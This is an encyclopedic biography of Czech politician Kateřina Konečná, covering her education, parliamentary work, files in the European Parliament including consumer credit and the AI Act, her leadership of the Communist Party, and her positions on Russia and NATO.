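# Kateřina Konečná: Czech politician and Member of the European Parliament

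## How did Kateřina Konečná enter Czech politics, and what did she do as a deputy?

Kateřina Konečná (born 20 January 1981) is a Czech politician who has sat in the European Parliament since July 2014. She led the Communist Party of Bohemia and Moravia (KSČM) from October 2021 until May 2026. On 21 October 2026 she announced that she had joined Patriots for Europe, a European Parliament group that most observers place on the far right, and two weeks later she left KSČM after 21 years as a member, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Europoslankyně Konečná odchází po 21 letech od komunistů* (2026). She now belongs to no national party, and Roman Roun, her successor as KSČM leader, has said she does not intend to join another.

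### The party and the parliament

KSČM is the Czech successor to the Communist Party of Czechoslovakia, which ruled the country from 1948 until the revolution of November 1989. Unlike the former ruling parties of Poland and Hungary, which renamed themselves and became social democratic, KSČM kept the word "communist" in its name. For three decades it also held seats in the Chamber of Deputies, the 200-member lower house of the Czech parliament. Other parties sometimes accepted its votes but never gave it ministers. Opponents still hold the past against it. In October 2026 Martin Kupka, leader of the centre-right Civic Democrats (ODS), challenged Prime Minister Andrej Babiš over working with a member of a party that had not broken with the old regime. Babiš, whose movement ANO belongs to Patriots for Europe, answered that ANO had kept the Communists out of the Chamber twice, in 2021 and 2025,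 as Luděk Májek reported in *Babiš ve Sněmovně hájil vstup Konečné k Patriotům* (2026).

The European Parliament has 720 members (MEPs), who sit by political group rather than by country. A group needs at least 23 MEPs from at least seven countries, and the groups divide speaking time, committee seats and reports among themselves. When the European Commission proposes a law, the proposal goes to a committee, where the groups bargain over who gets the report on it. The MEP who gets it, the rapporteur, drafts Parliament's position and leads the negotiations with the member states' governments. Each of the other groups can appoint a shadow rapporteur, who follows the file, proposes changes and negotiates compromises before the committee votes. Even a small group can shape a law this way if its shadow rapporteur works hard and the rapporteur wants the group's votes.

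Non-attached MEPs, who belong to no group, can speak, vote and propose amendments, but they are left out of most of the bargaining between groups. The left-wing commentator Jan Májíček wrote in *Konec Konečné* (2026) that the groups make the deals and the non-attached get whatever is left. Konečná was non-attached from 2024 to 2026 and, by Májíček's account, boasted then that she could still get important things through. When she joined the Patriots, she said she would now have more room to push what she had campaigned on, which comes close to admitting that being non-attached had limited her. Her main committee is Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO). In spring 2026 the European Parliament's *Kateřina KONEČNÁ* page also listed her as a substitute on the committees for the environment, public health and agriculture.

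### Education

Accounts of Konečná's education disagree, mainly about a degree from 2009. She attended grammar school in Nový Jičín, her home town in the north-east of the country, and completed a bachelor's degree in public administration at Masaryk University in Brno in 2003, according to PDC's *(Kateřina) Konečná*, an entry in a Dutch collection of political biographies. *Never say never*, an early 2004 interview by the Italian Catholic news agency AgenSIR, places these studies in Prague. This looks like a mistake, since she sat in parliament there.

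According to the European Cancer Organisation's *Kateřina Konečná MEP* (2020), she graduated from Masaryk in 2009 with an "engineer's degree" in public administration. PDC instead lists the degree under the University of Finance and Administration, a private university in Prague. A Czech catalogue of theses supports PDC's account. It lists Konečná's *Bezpečnost léků, účelná farmakologie a farmakoekonomika jako jeden ze základních pilířů reformy* (2009), on drug safety and the economics of medicines as a pillar of health reform, as a master's thesis from that university, defended on 2 February 2009. The name, school and year match hers, and the subject fits too, because health policy later took up much of her time as an MEP.

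Konečná holds the Czech title *Ing.* (*inženýr*, "engineer"), which Czech universities give to graduates of master's programmes in economics as well as technical fields. Her degree is in economics. In 2013 she took a second bachelor's degree in public administration at Masaryk's Faculty of Law. A full Czech law degree, which lawyers need to enter the bar, is a five-year master's course. Political Capital's *Kateřina Konečná*, a profile from July 2021, incorrectly credits her with degrees "in engineering and law".

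Her thesis for that bachelor's degree (again going by name, faculty and year), *Reforma veřejné správy jako proces decentralizace v moderním demokratickém státě* (2013), surveys how the Czech state rebuilt its administration after 1989. Konečná discussed the creation of regions and the transfer of powers to them fairly briefly. She focused on the reform's third phase, which covered the ministries, the civil service and electronic government, and asked why so little of it had happened. She also discussed the damage from delays to the civil service act, which parliament passed in 2002 and then repeatedly kept from taking effect while she was a deputy.

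### From the Young Democrats to the Chamber

Before joining KSČM, Konečná helped set up another party, the Young Democrats. She sat on its five-member founding committee in January 2000, days before her nineteenth birthday. Four years later she told AgenSIR that as a student she had cared about social issues affecting young people and about the right to study, and that her candidacy for parliament took shape in those years.

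In June 2002, Konečná ran for the Chamber as a non-party candidate on KSČM's list in the Moravian-Silesian Region, the coal and steel area around Ostrava. The party had its best election since 1989, winning 41 of the 200 seats, including hers. At 21, the constitutional minimum age for deputies, she was the youngest member of the Chamber. AgenSIR called her the youngest member of parliament in Europe, "perhaps in the world", but gave no evidence.

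Konečná joined KSČM in 2005, after three years as one of its deputies. Some profiles give 2000, possibly because they confuse the party with the Young Democrats. Political Capital gives 2005, and when Konečná resigned in November 2026, she said she had been a member for 21 years.

### Twelve years as a deputy

Voters re-elected her in 2006, 2010 and 2013. KSČM won 26 seats in each of the first two elections and 33 in the third, and stayed in opposition throughout. Her service has a short gap in 2013 because the deputies voted to dissolve the Chamber after Petr Nečas's centre-right government collapsed in June. The Chamber had no members from late August until the early election in October.

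Konečná started on the foreign affairs committee and later became one of its vice-chairs. After the 2006 election she also joined the environment committee. Political Capital lists her as an ordinary member of that committee, while some other profiles list her as a vice-chair. She ran the environment and youth portfolios within KSČM, and the European Cancer Organisation calls her the party's shadow environment minister.

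The European Cancer Organisation gives the fullest description of her legislative work, though a favourable one. It says she drafted bills and questions to ministers based on citizens' initiatives, and worked closely with a trade union association. Her causes were air pollution in the Moravian-Silesian Region, the Šumava National Park on the German and Austrian border, and the Waste Act. However, the organisation doesn't name any of her bills, and a deputy from a party with 26 seats and no coalition partners could rarely have got one passed. Her influence in these years is more likely to be found in committee work and public campaigns.

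The steelworks and mines in Konečná's constituency, near Ostrava, polluted the air but employed many of the residents. According to the European Cancer Organisation, she wanted environmental protection that would "help people and will not take their jobs". That approach is consistent with opposing the European Green Deal in its present form, a position Babiš said in 2026 that she shared with the Patriots.

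Májíček writes kindly about this period, although his column is in effect a political obituary of her. He recalls that many observers thought she might reform KSČM into a modern radical left party like Germany's Die Linke. He also thinks she was never a politician of ideas. He writes that she would study a regulation conscientiously but never wrote an article on why anyone should oppose capitalism. His judgement is hostile and made with hindsight, but the picture of a diligent legislator fits her choice of thesis topics.

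### The campaign against the US base

Konečná attracted the most attention as a deputy in the dispute over a proposed US radar station. In January 2007 the United States asked the Czech Republic to host the radar as part of a missile defence system, with the interceptor missiles going to Poland. The US government presented the system as protection against Iran. Russia objected, and opinion polls showed that most Czechs opposed the radar, but Mirek Topolánek's ODS-led government went ahead with negotiations.

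Konečná called for a referendum, which would have required parliament to pass a special constitutional act because Czech law had no general provision for national referendums. According to Political Capital, she argued that the system would make Czechs blind tools of American globalist policy. Májíček remembers her and the Social Democrat Lubomír Zaorálek as the two members of parliament who regularly turned up for the protest movement.

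The protesters had a real chance because the 2006 election had split the Chamber in half, with 100 seats for the Social Democrats and Communists together and 100 for the parties to their right. The Czech and American governments signed the treaties in 2008 and the Senate approved them, but Topolánek could not count on a majority among the deputies and withdrew the treaties from the Chamber in March 2009. His government fell later that month, and President Barack Obama dropped the plan in September. Májíček credits the campaign with a heavy political defeat for ODS and with strengthening the left against the next right-wing government. Konečná's own share in this is hard to isolate, because she was one of 26 Communist deputies, all of them opposed, and the Social Democrats brought far more votes. Years later she was still arguing against any military base in the country.

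### Observer, member, delegate, councillor

Konečná held several other seats while she was a deputy in Prague. The earliest was as an observer in the European Parliament, and most of the wrong dates in her profiles come from this role. The Czech Republic signed its treaty of accession to the European Union in April 2003 and joined on 1 May 2004. In the year between, the parliaments of the ten joining states sent some of their members to the European Parliament as observers, who could not vote. AgenSIR counted more than 150 observers, including 23 Czechs. Konečná described the job as learning how the institutions worked and gathering information on what enlargement would mean at home, such as the adoption of Community law. She followed the plenary sessions and the committee on employment and social affairs.

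The observers became full members on accession day and served until that July, when the first MEPs elected in the new member states took their seats. Konečná was therefore an MEP for 80 days in 2004 without having stood in a European election, and she sat with the left-wing group GUE/NGL. PDC counts her time as an observer as membership and lists her as an MEP from April 2003, which adds a year. It also dates her return to 1 June 2014, a month too early, because the new Parliament first met on 1 July and PDC itself lists her in the Chamber until 30 June.

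At 23, Konečná told AgenSIR that the European Union needed strong institutions and more centralised decisions, with due respect for differences, and added, "Perhaps we ought to follow the US model." This contrasts with the view Babiš attributed to her in October 2026, when he defended her move to the Patriots by saying that she shared their belief in a Europe of sovereign states.

From 2004 to 2014 she also belonged to the Czech delegation to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE). The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and its assembly is made up of members of national parliaments. Konečná alternated between being a representative and a substitute. PACE's *Ms Kateřina KONEČNÁ (Czechia, UEL)* page records work on health, social affairs and minority rights. Her highest post was third vice-chair of the Committee on Equality and Non-Discrimination,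 from January 2012 to January 2013.

Konečná ran for a council seat in the village of Starý Jičín in 2006 but lost. In 2010 she won a seat on the town council of neighbouring Nový Jičín, which she kept in the 2014, 2018 and 2022 elections. She was an MEP at the time of all three, and by 2022 she was also party leader.

| Period | Seat | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 June 2002 – 28 August 2013 | Chamber of Deputies | Deputy |
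| 23 April 2003 – 30 April 2004 | European Parliament | Observer |
| 1 May – 19 July 2004 | European Parliament | Member |
| 4 October 2004 – 22 January 2007 | PACE | Substitute |
| 22 January 2007 – 4 October 2010 | PACE | Representative |
| 4 October 2010 – 27 January 2014 | PACE | Substitute |
| From 16 October 2010 | Nový Jičín town council | Councillor |
| 26 October 2013 – 30 June 2014 | Chamber of Deputies | Deputy |
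| 27 January – 24 September 2014 | PACE | Representative |
| From 1 July 2014 | European Parliament | Member |

Konečná gave up her seat in the Chamber eight months into her last term. She had headed KSČM's list in the May 2014 European Parliament election, and this time she was elected.

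## What did she do in the European Parliament from 2014 to 2024?

Konečná headed KSČM's list in the May 2014 European election and received 28,154 preferential votes, which Czech voters can give to individual candidates on the list they choose. KSČM won 11% of the vote and three of the country's 21 seats. Konečná rejoined GUE/NGL, her group from 2004. Májíček recalls that she soon joined the Europe-wide campaign against two trade agreements, TTIP with the United States and CETA with Canada. Opponents feared that corporations would use them to sue governments for raising the minimum wage or tightening environmental rules. The TTIP talks stalled in 2016, but Parliament approved CETA in 2017.

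She led the list again in 2019 and tried to broaden it. Non-party candidates joined, as did the small Party of Democratic Socialism, whose member Andrej Bóna was second on the list. Májíček thought the campaign resembled those of the western European left and might have given some left-wing voters an acceptable alternative. The list won about 165,000 votes, almost as many as KSČM had in 2014, but turnout had risen from 18% to 29%, so the party's share fell to 6.9% and only Konečná won a seat.

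### Posts and committees

In her first full term, Konečná worked mainly on the environment and public health committee. She was also a vice-chair of the special committee on pesticides, which Parliament set up in 2018 after a dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate. From December 2015 to July 2019 she was treasurer of the GUE/NGL group. After 2019 her main seats were on the internal market and consumer protection committee and the transport committee, and she was a substitute on the environment committee.

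Konečná worked on health policy in both terms. For five years she was Parliament's contact person for the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, according to the European Cancer Organisation. She worked on the EU's rules for medical devices and on the joint assessment of new medicines and treatments. From September 2020 she coordinated her group's work on the special committee on cancer, and she was later a shadow rapporteur for the report of the special committee on COVID-19. From 2014 she also sat on the delegation for relations with the South Caucasus, which covers Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia.

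She followed many files. Parltrack's *40 Shadow reports of Kateřina KONEČNÁ*, a list on a site that republishes Parliament's data, includes the law that made USB-C the common charging port for phones and tablets, the reform of EU medicines law, reports on medicine shortages and addictive design in online services, and rules on lorry drivers' rest periods. Parltrack's *69 Shadow opinions of Kateřina KONEČNÁ* covers files on which her committee only advised the lead committee. About 30 of those opinions concern the EU budget or the yearly approval of EU bodies' accounts, which is mostly routine work. These totals are weak evidence of influence because a small group has to spread its files over few people, and her reports as rapporteur are better evidence.

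### Palm oil

Konečná drafted the environment committee's resolution on palm oil, Parliament's first on the subject. MEPs adopted it on 4 April 2017 by 640 votes to 18, with 28 abstentions (European Parliament, *Palm oil and deforestation of rainforests*, 2017). They linked the spread of plantations to forest fires, drained peatland, soil erosion and species loss. They also named soy, beef and maize as causes of deforestation.

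The resolution mainly called for a single certification scheme for palm oil entering the EU, in place of competing labels, and a phase-out by 2020 of the use of vegetable oils that drive deforestation, according to *European Parliament votes to tighten rules on palm oil*, a report from IFT, a US association of food scientists. *European Parliament approves report on sustainable palm oil* (2017), from Forest Peoples Programme, a group that works with indigenous peoples, described the phase-out as applying to palm oil in biofuels. In a statement quoted by IFT, Konečná called for "an open debate with all players" about producing palm oil without cutting down forests and in decent human rights conditions. She did not ask for a ban on palm oil itself.

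The resolution was not a law, and Konečná acknowledged that it was "up to the Commission how it acts upon it". The Commission and the member states moved more slowly than Parliament had asked. In 2018 the EU agreed to phase out by 2030 biofuels with a high risk of causing deforestation, and the next year the Commission put palm oil in that category. Konečná's resolution was one of several pressures behind these decisions, and her own influence is hard to measure. She was also a shadow rapporteur on the 2023 regulation against importing goods produced on newly cleared land.

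### Consumer credit

Konečná's most important file as rapporteur was the consumer credit directive, procedure 2021/0171(COD). The existing directive, from 2008, covered loans between €200 and €75,000 and predated most lending by phone and "buy now, pay later" offers at online checkouts. On 30 June 2021 the Commission proposed a replacement that would also cover smaller loans, interest-free credit and loans arranged through crowdfunding sites. Lenders would have to check more carefully whether a borrower could repay, and each member state would have to cap the cost of credit.

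Konečná wrote the draft report for IMCO, which adopted its version on 12 July 2022 by 42 votes to 1, with 1 abstention. That version markedly strengthened the Commission's proposal, according to Agence Europe's *Online credit agreements, MEPs markedly strengthen consumer protection against overindebtedness*. European Sources Online, a guide to EU documents, attributes that day's vote to the full Parliament, but 44 votes are too few for anything but a committee. Negotiators for Parliament and the member states reached a compromise on 2 December 2022.

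The full Parliament adopted the compromise on 12 September 2023 by 608 votes to 8, with 15 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Consumer credits* (2023) lists the main changes to the Commission's text:

- Advertisements must carry a clear warning that borrowing money costs money. They may not suggest that a loan will improve the borrower's finances.
- The main facts about a loan, including its total cost and the price of paying late, must appear prominently at the start of a standard form.
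- Lenders may not use health data or other sensitive personal data to judge whether someone can repay, and may not draw on social networks.
- Borrowers in difficulty must have access to independent debt advice at little cost.
- Customers must have at least three days to compare insurance offers linked to a loan.

The rules do not cover loans above €100,000, except unsecured loans for renovating a home. They also do not apply when a shop lets a customer pay later, if no outside lender (such as a buy-now-pay-later firm) is involved, the customer pays no interest and the full price is due within 50 days.

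The best-known change concerns people who have had cancer. Insurers often charged them more for loan insurance, or refused it, years after their treatment had ended. Under the directive, each member state must set a period, no longer than 15 years from the end of treatment, after which insurers may no longer use a past cancer diagnosis for such a policy. Ending Discrimination Against Cancer Survivors' *The European Parliament Approves the Consumer Credit Directive* (2023) credits Konečná with an "instrumental role" in getting the clause included. The praise comes from campaigners who had wanted the clause, but it fits her work on the cancer committee. In February 2022, Parliament had asked for a stricter limit of 10 years, or 5 for patients who fell ill before the age of 18.

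It is difficult to tell which changes were Konečná's. A note by the Council of the European Union (2023) names her as the author of the draft report, but the text MEPs adopted was a single amendment they had already agreed with the governments. Parliament did not get everything it wanted. The Commission had proposed compulsory caps on the cost of credit, but the final directive requires measures against excessive costs and mentions caps only as an example. The Council approved the text on 9 October 2023, and it became Directive 2023/2225, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026.

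### The AI Act

Konečná followed artificial intelligence for several years before the AI Act reached a vote. In 2020 she was a shadow rapporteur for opinions on two sets of recommendations to the Commission, one on the ethics of AI and one on who should pay when an AI system causes damage. Parltrack lists the ethics opinion twice, presumably because she followed it for two committees. She was also a shadow rapporteur for an opinion on AI in international law, covering both military and civilian uses. She had a larger role on a report about AI for European consumers, because IMCO led on that file. All four files were requests or statements of opinion, not laws.

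The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The law bans a few uses of AI, sets strict requirements for uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and leaves most other systems alone. Parliament gave the file to IMCO and the civil liberties committee (LIBE) jointly. The rapporteurs were the Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei for IMCO and the Romanian liberal Dragoş Tudorache for LIBE. The Left's shadow rapporteurs were Konečná in IMCO and Cornelia Ernst, a German MEP from Die Linke, in LIBE.

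Konečná's role in IMCO gave her a direct part in negotiating the text. She also had a much smaller role as a shadow rapporteur for the transport committee's opinion. That committee could suggest changes on matters such as vehicles and aviation, but IMCO and LIBE could reject them. The Act also leaves most requirements for vehicles and aircraft to separate safety laws, so the transport committee had less to decide.

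It is unclear how Konečná and Ernst divided the work. The formal split suggests that Konečná handled product rules and Ernst handled policing and surveillance, but the committees negotiated one text together and the two may have divided it differently. Ernst was the more visible of the two on this law and was the group's guest on The Left's podcast episode about it.

According to the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023), the two committees jointly adopted Parliament's draft position on 11 May 2023 by 83 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. Konečná and Ernst voted against it, as did two other members of The Left. Another two abstained, so nobody from the group supported the text. Konečná and Ernst's opposition was unusual because shadow rapporteurs generally vote for a compromise they have helped to negotiate. A month later, in the debate recorded in the European Parliament's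 *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023), Tudorache thanked all the shadow rapporteurs for how they had "come together around this text".

In that debate Benifei said the committees had added rules for systems like ChatGPT to the Commission's proposal. Their text would also require users of high-risk systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights, and employers to discuss AI in the workplace with trade unions. The committees had extended the list of banned practices to include predictive policing, the mass collection of facial images from the internet and live facial recognition in public spaces.

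Parliament adopted this position on 14 June 2023, and talks with the governments began that evening, as Agence Europe reported. The final text came back to Parliament on 13 March 2024. It kept rules for general-purpose AI and a right for consumers to complain, but it only limited police use of biometric identification, which Parliament had wanted to ban.

| Date | Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Konečná |
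|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May 2023 | IMCO and LIBE, draft position | 83 | 7 | 12 | Against |
| 14 June 2023 | Full Parliament, negotiating position | 499 | 28 | 93 | Unconfirmed |
| 13 March 2024 | Full Parliament, final text | 523 | 46 | 49 | Unconfirmed |

Her group's votes do not show how Konečná voted on the AI Act in March 2024. HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* lists 21 members of The Left against the final text, 4 in favour and 4 abstaining, while 8 did not vote. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2024) shows that she voted that day, in favour of a procedural request just before the AI Act came up. She may have voted against the Act, as she did in committee and as most of her group did, but that is a guess.

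Her reasons are even harder to establish. Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, put the number of amendments at 3,300, and it is unclear which of them Konečná signed. She has no confirmed speech in the June debate and no known statement explaining her vote against the law in May. The Left described the law as a rushed job that put profits before people, but she may not have shared that view. The other three members who voted against it in May were from the centre-right and the right, so her objection was not necessarily a left-wing one.

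### Azerbaijan and the steel industry

The Czech branch of Transparency International described Konečná's approach in the European Parliament as pro-Azerbaijani, referring to a motion in which MEPs criticised the persecution of human rights defenders in Azerbaijan. Before that, in 2013, she was a deputy and belonged to the Czech–Azerbaijani friendship group. That year she supported a resolution marking the 21st anniversary of the Khojaly massacre, in which Armenian forces killed hundreds of Azerbaijani civilians. Critics called the resolution biased and said it harmed Czech relations with the region.

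The evidence for her votes in the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) is weaker. In January 2013 the assembly rejected a resolution on political prisoners in Azerbaijan by 125 votes to 79. Some accounts say Konečná voted against it, but they rely on a separate 2012 report about how to define a political prisoner. Her PACE page lists no votes, but it shows that she was a substitute at the time, and substitutes vote only in place of an absent member. Without the roll call, the claim is unproven. Konečná does not appear to have publicly answered the criticism of her positions on Azerbaijan.

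Critics on the left have accused Konečná of lobbying for heavy industry. Matěj Stropnický, a former leader of the Czech Greens who later became her ally, called her a lobbyist for the steel company ArcelorMittal. Májíček repeats the charge and considers it fair because she regularly defended heavy industry. He argues that a Communist should regard the interests of workers and owners as irreconcilable, and that Konečná ended up defending Czech business. He does not claim that ArcelorMittal paid her or gave her instructions.

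Májíček quotes no direct reply from her but reports her usual argument, that she wanted to save jobs. ArcelorMittal owned the Ostrava steelworks, one of the largest employers in her home region, until 2019. Any politician from there would have had reason to defend the industry, and as a deputy she had argued that environmental rules should not put people out of work. Parltrack's *80 Written questions of Kateřina KONEČNÁ* includes two questions about steel, one on the EU's safeguard measures against steel imports and the other on the industry's future. It also includes a question about holding multinational corporations accountable for their effects on people and the planet, and another about illegal logging in Romania's primeval forests.

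## How did she come to lead the Communist Party, and what happened under her?

### The challenge to Filip

Konečná first ran for leader of the Communist Party (KSČM) on 21 April 2018, at a party congress in Nymburk. Vojtěch Filip had led the party since 2005 and had won another four-year term in 2016. But in the October 2017 parliamentary election the party fell from 33 seats to 15, its worst result since 1989, and it decided to hold a new leadership vote.

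A month before the congress, Fleš (2018), a magazine from Charles University in Prague, placed Konečná and the vice-chair Jiří Dolejš in the party's "liberal wing". It reported that the liberals still backed the incumbent, Filip, and that the demand for change came mainly from the "Stalinist wing" around another vice-chair, Josef Skála. Konečná ran against both men. Filip received 110 votes in the first round, Skála 105 and Konečná 79, according to Prague Business Journal's *Vojtech Filip Re-Elected Communist Party Leader* (2018). Filip then beat Skála 165 to 143. Skála gained 38 votes between the rounds, although only 14 more delegates voted, so some of Konečná's supporters probably preferred Skála to Filip.

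The delegates made her a vice-chair the same day, while Dolejš and Skála lost their posts.

### Support for Babiš's government

The congress took place while Andrej Babiš was trying to form a government. His party, ANO, had won the 2017 election with 78 seats, but his first cabinet had lost a confidence vote. A coalition with the Social Democrats would have 93 of the 200 seats, so it needed Communist support. Radio Prague International's *Daily news summary* noted that KSČM had important influence over the formation of a government for the first time since 1989. Filip dismissed the objection that Communists should not deal with an oligarch, saying he was negotiating with the election winner.

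In July 2018 the Communist deputies helped the new cabinet win its confidence vote by 105 to 91. KSČM took no ministries, but in return for its votes it got some of its programme through, including a tax on the compensation that the state pays churches for property seized under communism. The Constitutional Court struck down the tax in 2019.

China-CEE Institute's *Congress of the Communist Party* (2021) argues that the arrangement hurt KSČM because ANO adopted left-wing policies and took voters from both its partners, and because the Communists no longer looked like a radical alternative. The institute, a Budapest think tank founded by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, is sympathetic to the party, which makes the criticism more credible. But the deal cannot explain the whole decline. KSČM had already lost almost half its voters between 2013 and 2017, before it supported Babiš, and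 Fleš put the average age of its members at 77.

As a vice-chair, Konečná shared responsibility for KSČM's agreement with Babiš until April 2021, when she gave up the post and Milan Krajča replaced her. The party ended the agreement that month. She was therefore no longer in the top leadership at the October election.

Filip had announced a year earlier, after heavy losses in the regional elections, that he would not seek another term. The pandemic twice delayed the congress to choose his successor. CNN Prima News reported that the party's central committee then postponed it until after the parliamentary election because most members wanted to concentrate on the campaign. Konečná had declared her candidacy in March 2020 and was the favourite before the vote, according to Prague Business Journal. KSČM was polling at about 5%, the minimum for entering the Chamber.

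The Communist Party won 3.6% of the vote in the election on 8 and 9 October 2021 and lost all its seats in the Chamber for the first time. The Social Democrats also lost all their seats, with 4.65%.

### Leader of a party without deputies

Two weeks later, on 23 October, Konečná became the first woman to lead KSČM. She won in the first round with 175 votes (55.73%), against 70 for Skála, 63 for Hana Aulická Jírovcová, whom Filip had endorsed, and 6 for Jan Zámarský. Radio Prague International's *MEP Kateřina Konečná elected Communist Party leader* gives the same figures for Skála and Aulická Jírovcová but puts Konečná's total at "160 out of 175 votes", which would leave only 15 votes for all her rivals. The delegates chose Petr Šimůnek as first vice-chair, and Konečná said she would stay in the European Parliament, according to iROZHLAS, the Czech public radio's news site.

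Her early plans were conventionally left-wing, with strongly progressive taxes, new taxes on banks and multinational companies, and more cooperatives and employee-owned firms. She was open to joint lists with the Social Democrats in local elections but ruled them out for the Chamber because the two parties' policies differed too much. The China-CEE Institute thought the Social Democrats' decline gave KSČM a unique opportunity to lead the Czech left.

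In May 2022 the party re-elected her with 254 of 286 votes. She ran unopposed because Skála and Krajča had withdrawn before the vote. Radio Prague International's *Kateřina Konečná reelected head of Communist Party* still described her as representing the liberal wing, but the old division between liberals and hardliners was becoming less useful for understanding the party, because it had now chosen Skála, the hardliner she had beaten seven months before, for the presidential election.

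### Stačilo!

Konečná announced the Stačilo! alliance on 4 December 2023. It grew out of the protests against Petr Fiala's centre-right government, above all the rallies under the slogan "Czech Republic First". Májíček writes that the rest of the left stayed away from these rallies, so only the Communists spoke for the left there. The crowds were disappointed and angry but agreed on little else. Some of the organisers came from the far right, and Konečná attended only occasionally.

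KSČM's first partners were two small parties, the United Democrats – Association of Independents and the Czech National Social Party, and independent candidates. The alliance combined Communist demands, such as state control of key industries, with opposition to the Green Deal and to arming Ukraine. It also wanted a referendum on membership of the EU and NATO. Konečná and her allies presented the alliance as a way to unite left-wing and patriotic voters who opposed the government.

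The Stačilo! alliance did well at first. In the European election of June 2024, it won 9.56% of the vote and two of the 21 Czech seats. Konečná took one, and the other went to Ondřej Dostál, a health insurance lawyer who had briefly belonged to the liberal Pirate Party. In the regional elections that September, the alliance won about 50 of the 675 seats on regional councils, compared with 13 for KSČM in 2020.

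Stačilo! registered as a political party in October 2024, with the blogger Daniel Sterzik as its founder. Czech law requires 5% of the vote from a single party, 8% from a coalition of two and 11% from a larger coalition. The allies put their candidates on the new party's list, so they needed only 5%.

The Social Democrats, now called SOCDEM, joined the list for the 2025 parliamentary election after difficult negotiations. Konečná had ruled out such cooperation four years earlier. Several prominent Social Democrats, including the former minister Jiří Dienstbier, left their party in protest.

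### The 2025 defeat and the handover to Roun

Stačilo! won about 4.3% on 3 and 4 October 2025 and no seats. Babiš's ANO won the election with 34.5%.

| Election | List | Votes | Share | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Deputies, October 2017 | KSČM | 393,100 | 7.76% | 15 of 200 |
| Chamber of Deputies, October 2021 | KSČM | 193,817 | 3.60% | 0 of 200 |
| European Parliament, June 2024 | Stačilo! | 283,935 | 9.56% | 2 of 21 |
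| Chamber of Deputies, October 2025 | Stačilo! | About 242,000 | 4.3% | 0 of 200 |

Stačilo!'s high share in 2024 was partly due to low turnout. Only 36% of Czechs voted in the European election, compared with 69% in 2025, and a protest party with committed supporters wins a larger share when other people stay at home. But turnout doesn't explain the whole decline, because Stačilo! also lost about 40,000 votes between the two elections, even with SOCDEM on its list.

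Later that month Konečná offered to resign as KSČM leader, but she stayed for another seven months. Some profiles wrongly say she left when she made the offer. The party held an extraordinary congress after the election. In *Sjezd KSČM?*, Dolejš (2026) accuses the congress of failing to face up to the defeat. Dolejš, her former ally in the liberal wing, has a grievance against KSČM, which had expelled him after he criticised its course.

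Konečná did not run at the regular congress in Prague, where the party's spokesman, Roman Roun, became leader on 30 May 2026. He beat Krajča in the second round, according to Ground News' *Former Spokesman Roun Becomes New Communist Party Chairman*. Dolejš dismissed Roun and his deputies as practically unknown to the public and put the membership at 15,000, mostly pensioners. The China-CEE Institute had counted about 26,000 in 2021. If both figures are right, KSČM lost over 40% of its members in less than five years under Konečná, though the party was shrinking at a similar pace before she took over.

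### Russia, Ukraine and NATO

Konečná held her views on Russia long before Stačilo! existed. Political Capital, a Hungarian research institute, followed her public statements until July 2021. She called for "balanced" relations with Russia and for years opposed EU sanctions against it. In 2015 she complained of anti-Russian hysteria in the EU and said the European Parliament was incapable of judging the state of Russian democracy.

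She also objected to a resolution the European Parliament adopted in 2019, which blamed the pact between Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union for opening the way to the Second World War. Konečná said she was the only Czech MEP to vote against it. She argued that the EU wanted to erase historical memory by blaming both countries, and suspected that it would end up blaming only Russia.

In 2020 she signed an appeal for an immediate end to sanctions against several countries, including Russia and Iran. She said some of the sanctioned countries had helped Europe during the pandemic. She also asked Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, about lifting sanctions that endangered people's health. Borrell replied that the EU aimed its sanctions at the people responsible for the policies it wanted to change.

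Konečná's statements about Russia from April 2021 look worst in hindsight. While Russia was massing troops near Ukraine, she criticised NATO and Ukraine for moving their own forces towards the Russian border. She later posted a map of NATO bases that suggested the alliance was encircling Russia. Also in April, the Czech government accused Russian military intelligence of blowing up an ammunition depot in Vrbětice in 2014, killing two people. Konečná doubted that Russia was responsible, suggested that the affair was a fraud directed against it, and accused politicians who condemned Russia of warmongering. In 2024 Czech police concluded that Russian agents had carried out the attack.

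Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 did not change her basic view that the West should seek an accommodation with Moscow. In July 2024 she wrote to Foreign Minister Jan Lipavský to protest a planned visit to Prague by soldiers from a Ukrainian brigade founded by veterans of the Azov Regiment. Ukrainska Pravda's *Czech Communist MEP complains to Foreign Ministry about Azov fighters visiting Prague* quotes the letter, in which she said the regiment represented neo-Nazism and cited past criticism by the UN human rights office. She wanted the government to express disapproval of the event. Lipavský questioned which country had elected her and replied that if anyone resembled the Nazis, it was Russia.

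Her critics mainly accuse her of repeating Kremlin propaganda. *Communist plans announced by Czech MEP Konečná align with Putin's* (2025), a hostile opinion piece on the Roma news site Romea.cz, quotes a television appearance in which she said "I am not a supporter of Vladimir Putin" and called him an oligarch who did not govern Russia as she would like. But she added that "he is just defending his country from jeopardy". She also argued that EU and NATO membership for Ukraine would not calm the conflict.

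Some profiles go further and say she claimed that the "collective West" started the war and that Russia is its victim. In Romea.cz's article, this is the writers' interpretation of her remark, not a quotation. The interpretation is plausible, since Putin also justifies the invasion as self-defence, but she criticised Putin in the same appearance.

Under Konečná, KSČM wanted the Czech Republic to leave NATO. The party had opposed membership since before the country joined in 1999, so she inherited this position, and it fits her earlier campaign against the US radar.

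### The argument over strategy

Májíček believes that Stačilo! moved KSČM towards the far right. He writes that the alliance normalised anti-Ukrainian racism in the party and reinforced its existing Islamophobia. He also points to candidates such as Jana Bobošíková, an admirer of the right-wing former president Václav Klaus, and another who led training for a home guard. In his view, the mismatch between the left-wing programme and the candidates was one reason for the defeat in 2025, along with the loss of protest votes to ANO.

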